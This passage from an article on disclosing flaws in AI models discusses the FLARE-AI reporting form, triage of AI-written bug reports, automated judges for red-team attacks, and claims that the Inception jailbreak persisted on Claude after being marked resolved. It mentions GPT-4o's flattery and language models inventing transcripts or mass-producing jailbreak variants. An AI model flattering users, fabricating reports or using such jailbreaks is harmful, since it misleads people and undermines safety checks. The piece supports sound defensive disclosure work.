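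The form has up to 30 fields, six of them required. The reporter can download the completed report or choose recipients from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. FLARE-AI keeps no central copy by default, which reduces the risk that criminals will break in and find a list of unrepaired flaws. Reports are machine-readable, so recipients can load them into their own systems without retyping them.

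One sensible change from the consultation was that the form now has separate questions about severity for an individual and for society. Academics had pointed out that flattery may look trivial in one conversation but do serious harm across millions. A report of flattery by the April 2025 version of GPT-4o might have scored low for individual severity and high for societal severity.

The evidence for FLARE-AI so far covers only whether people can use it. In test sessions, security researchers filled in early versions of the form for real flaws they had previously found, and ran into unclear terms and questions without an "unknown" option. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work whether the form leads to more reports, faster triage or more repairs.

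They also did not consult ordinary users. Fourteen of their experts were academics and nine worked for AI developers, and most of the organisations were North American or European. The form is meant to serve everyday users as well as specialists, and watching a few dozen people try to report a bad medical answer would help show whether it does.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the development of FLARE-AI, and several organisations have committed to connecting their systems to it. These commitments cover the delivery of reports, but do not require a company to read a report by a certain date or tell the finder what happened.

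### Sorting reports when AI writes them

Easier reporting will bring in more bad reports as well as more good ones. Hale reported that AI-written submissions led GitHub to restructure its bug bounty in July 2026. That October, Google was reported to have frozen its bounty for open-source software for the same reason. Both programmes dealt with ordinary software, where a reviewer can at least run the code to check whether the bug exists.

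Flaws in AI models give careless or dishonest reporters more opportunities to submit false or redundant reports. A language model can write a convincing account of a conversation that never took place. It can also produce hundreds of working variations on one jailbreak that give the developer no new information. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues about such near-duplicates and suggested that the reporting system compare reports by meaning instead of looking for identical text.

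A form that sends one report to many places could make this worse. At half an hour per report, 1,000 worthless reports take 500 hours to assess if each goes to one recipient, and 6,000 hours if each goes to 12. A coordinator that checked every report once before passing it on would avoid most of the extra work. It would need staff and money, and the companies that benefit should probably fund it.

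Refusing all reports that involve AI would be a mistake. OpenAI paid researchers who had used Claude to find a way into its systems. They were from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. A reviewer needs to know whether the flaw is real, and can tell little about that from who or what wrote the report.

AI developers have one advantage over software companies in checking reports. If a report includes the exact prompts, a script can run them a hundred times and count the failures before any person reads the report. If it includes an identifier for the conversation, the developer can look up the original and catch an invented transcript. Developers asked for such identifiers during the FLARE-AI consultation, preferably with a link that the product creates automatically, because most users wouldn't otherwise know where to find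 one.

#### Can AI do the sorting?

AI already judges most attacks in research because there are too many for people to review. One of the practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* had helped run a competition with more than two million interactions, and said it wasn't feasible to hire people to read them all. Another combined three automated judges in the hope that their errors would differ. The simplest only looked for harmful words, and he acknowledged that it often produced false positives and false negatives.

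The comparison by Wan and colleagues gives an idea of how much reading such judges could save. A person who read only the 112 responses on which the eight judges disagreed, plus the ten that all eight called successful attacks, would have had 88% less to read. That person would still have seen at least 39 of the 48 responses that the human annotator considered successful. The other nine were either among the ten or among the responses that every judge dismissed, which the person would have missed.

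That saving is useful, but judging whether a reply is harmful is only part of triage. Somebody also has to decide whether the company already knew about the flaw, whether another report describes the same flaw in different words, and how urgent it is. The study by Wan and colleagues doesn't test any of this. It also used responses that researchers had collected themselves, whereas bounty submissions come from people who would profit from fooling the judge.

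A company could test an AI sorter on 1,000 old reports from its own archive, including 50 that led to repairs. It would hide the outcomes and count how many of the 50 the software ranks near the top. It should look most closely at the ones the software misses. If those are mostly about bias or come from people writing in a second language, the software would save time by discarding the reports the company most needs outsiders to provide.

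### When a company says a flaw is fixed

CERT credits David Kuszmar with reporting Inception. In *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, an essay for IEEE Spectrum, Kuszmar (2026) described how he had found several weaknesses that affected nearly all major language models. He called for slower deployment, more openness and large-scale research into the safety of these models.

iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site, follows the story to December. It does so without naming the researcher, but the details match Kuszmar. He had found seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude. He reported those two to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before the company's stock market debut in November, he tried Inception again with exactly the same prompts, and says that it still worked. That was about 19 months after CERT's note. He also says that Anthropic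 did not answer his reports.

The account comes from one side, and "resolved" could mean several things. Anthropic may have closed the report without changing anything. It may have fixed its 2025 models and then lost the fix when it trained new ones. The fix may have covered only some products, or lowered the success rate without eliminating the problem. Anthropic may also have decided that the answers contained nothing dangerous. That would be consistent with its response to Pliny the Liberator's claim about Fable 5. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic denied the posted examples showed a jailbreak.

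The right response depends on which explanation is correct. If the answers were harmless, Anthropic owed the finder an explanation but perhaps not a fix. If an old flaw came back in a new model, the company needs to retest previously reported flaws before each release. Kuszmar used the same prompts word for word, so even a crude block on those exact prompts would have stopped him, though not somebody who paraphrased them.

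Software companies also leave reported flaws unfixed. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) describes dozens of flaws that the firm Alt Security found in products built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic introduced for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Some of the products were from Amazon, and the researchers did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems. Alt Security said fixes were available for the five flaws it had identified publicly, but many of the dozens it had disclosed privately still had no fix.

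It is unclear whether publicity got the five flaws fixed. Longpre and colleagues cite research in which disclosure greatly sped up software companies' repairs. But security firms often wait for a fix before they publish, so the five flaws may have become public because they were fixed. The dates on which Alt Security reported each flaw, published it and saw it repaired would show whether publication or repair came first.

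Dates would help with AI flaws as well. FLARE-AI is designed to let recipients send status updates back to the finder. A useful update would give the model version, the date and how many times the company had tried the reported prompts. If Anthropic ran the Inception prompts 300 times on each new model and they never worked, it could say with 95% confidence that they succeed no more than about 1% of the time. The test would cost very little, and the finder could repeat it.
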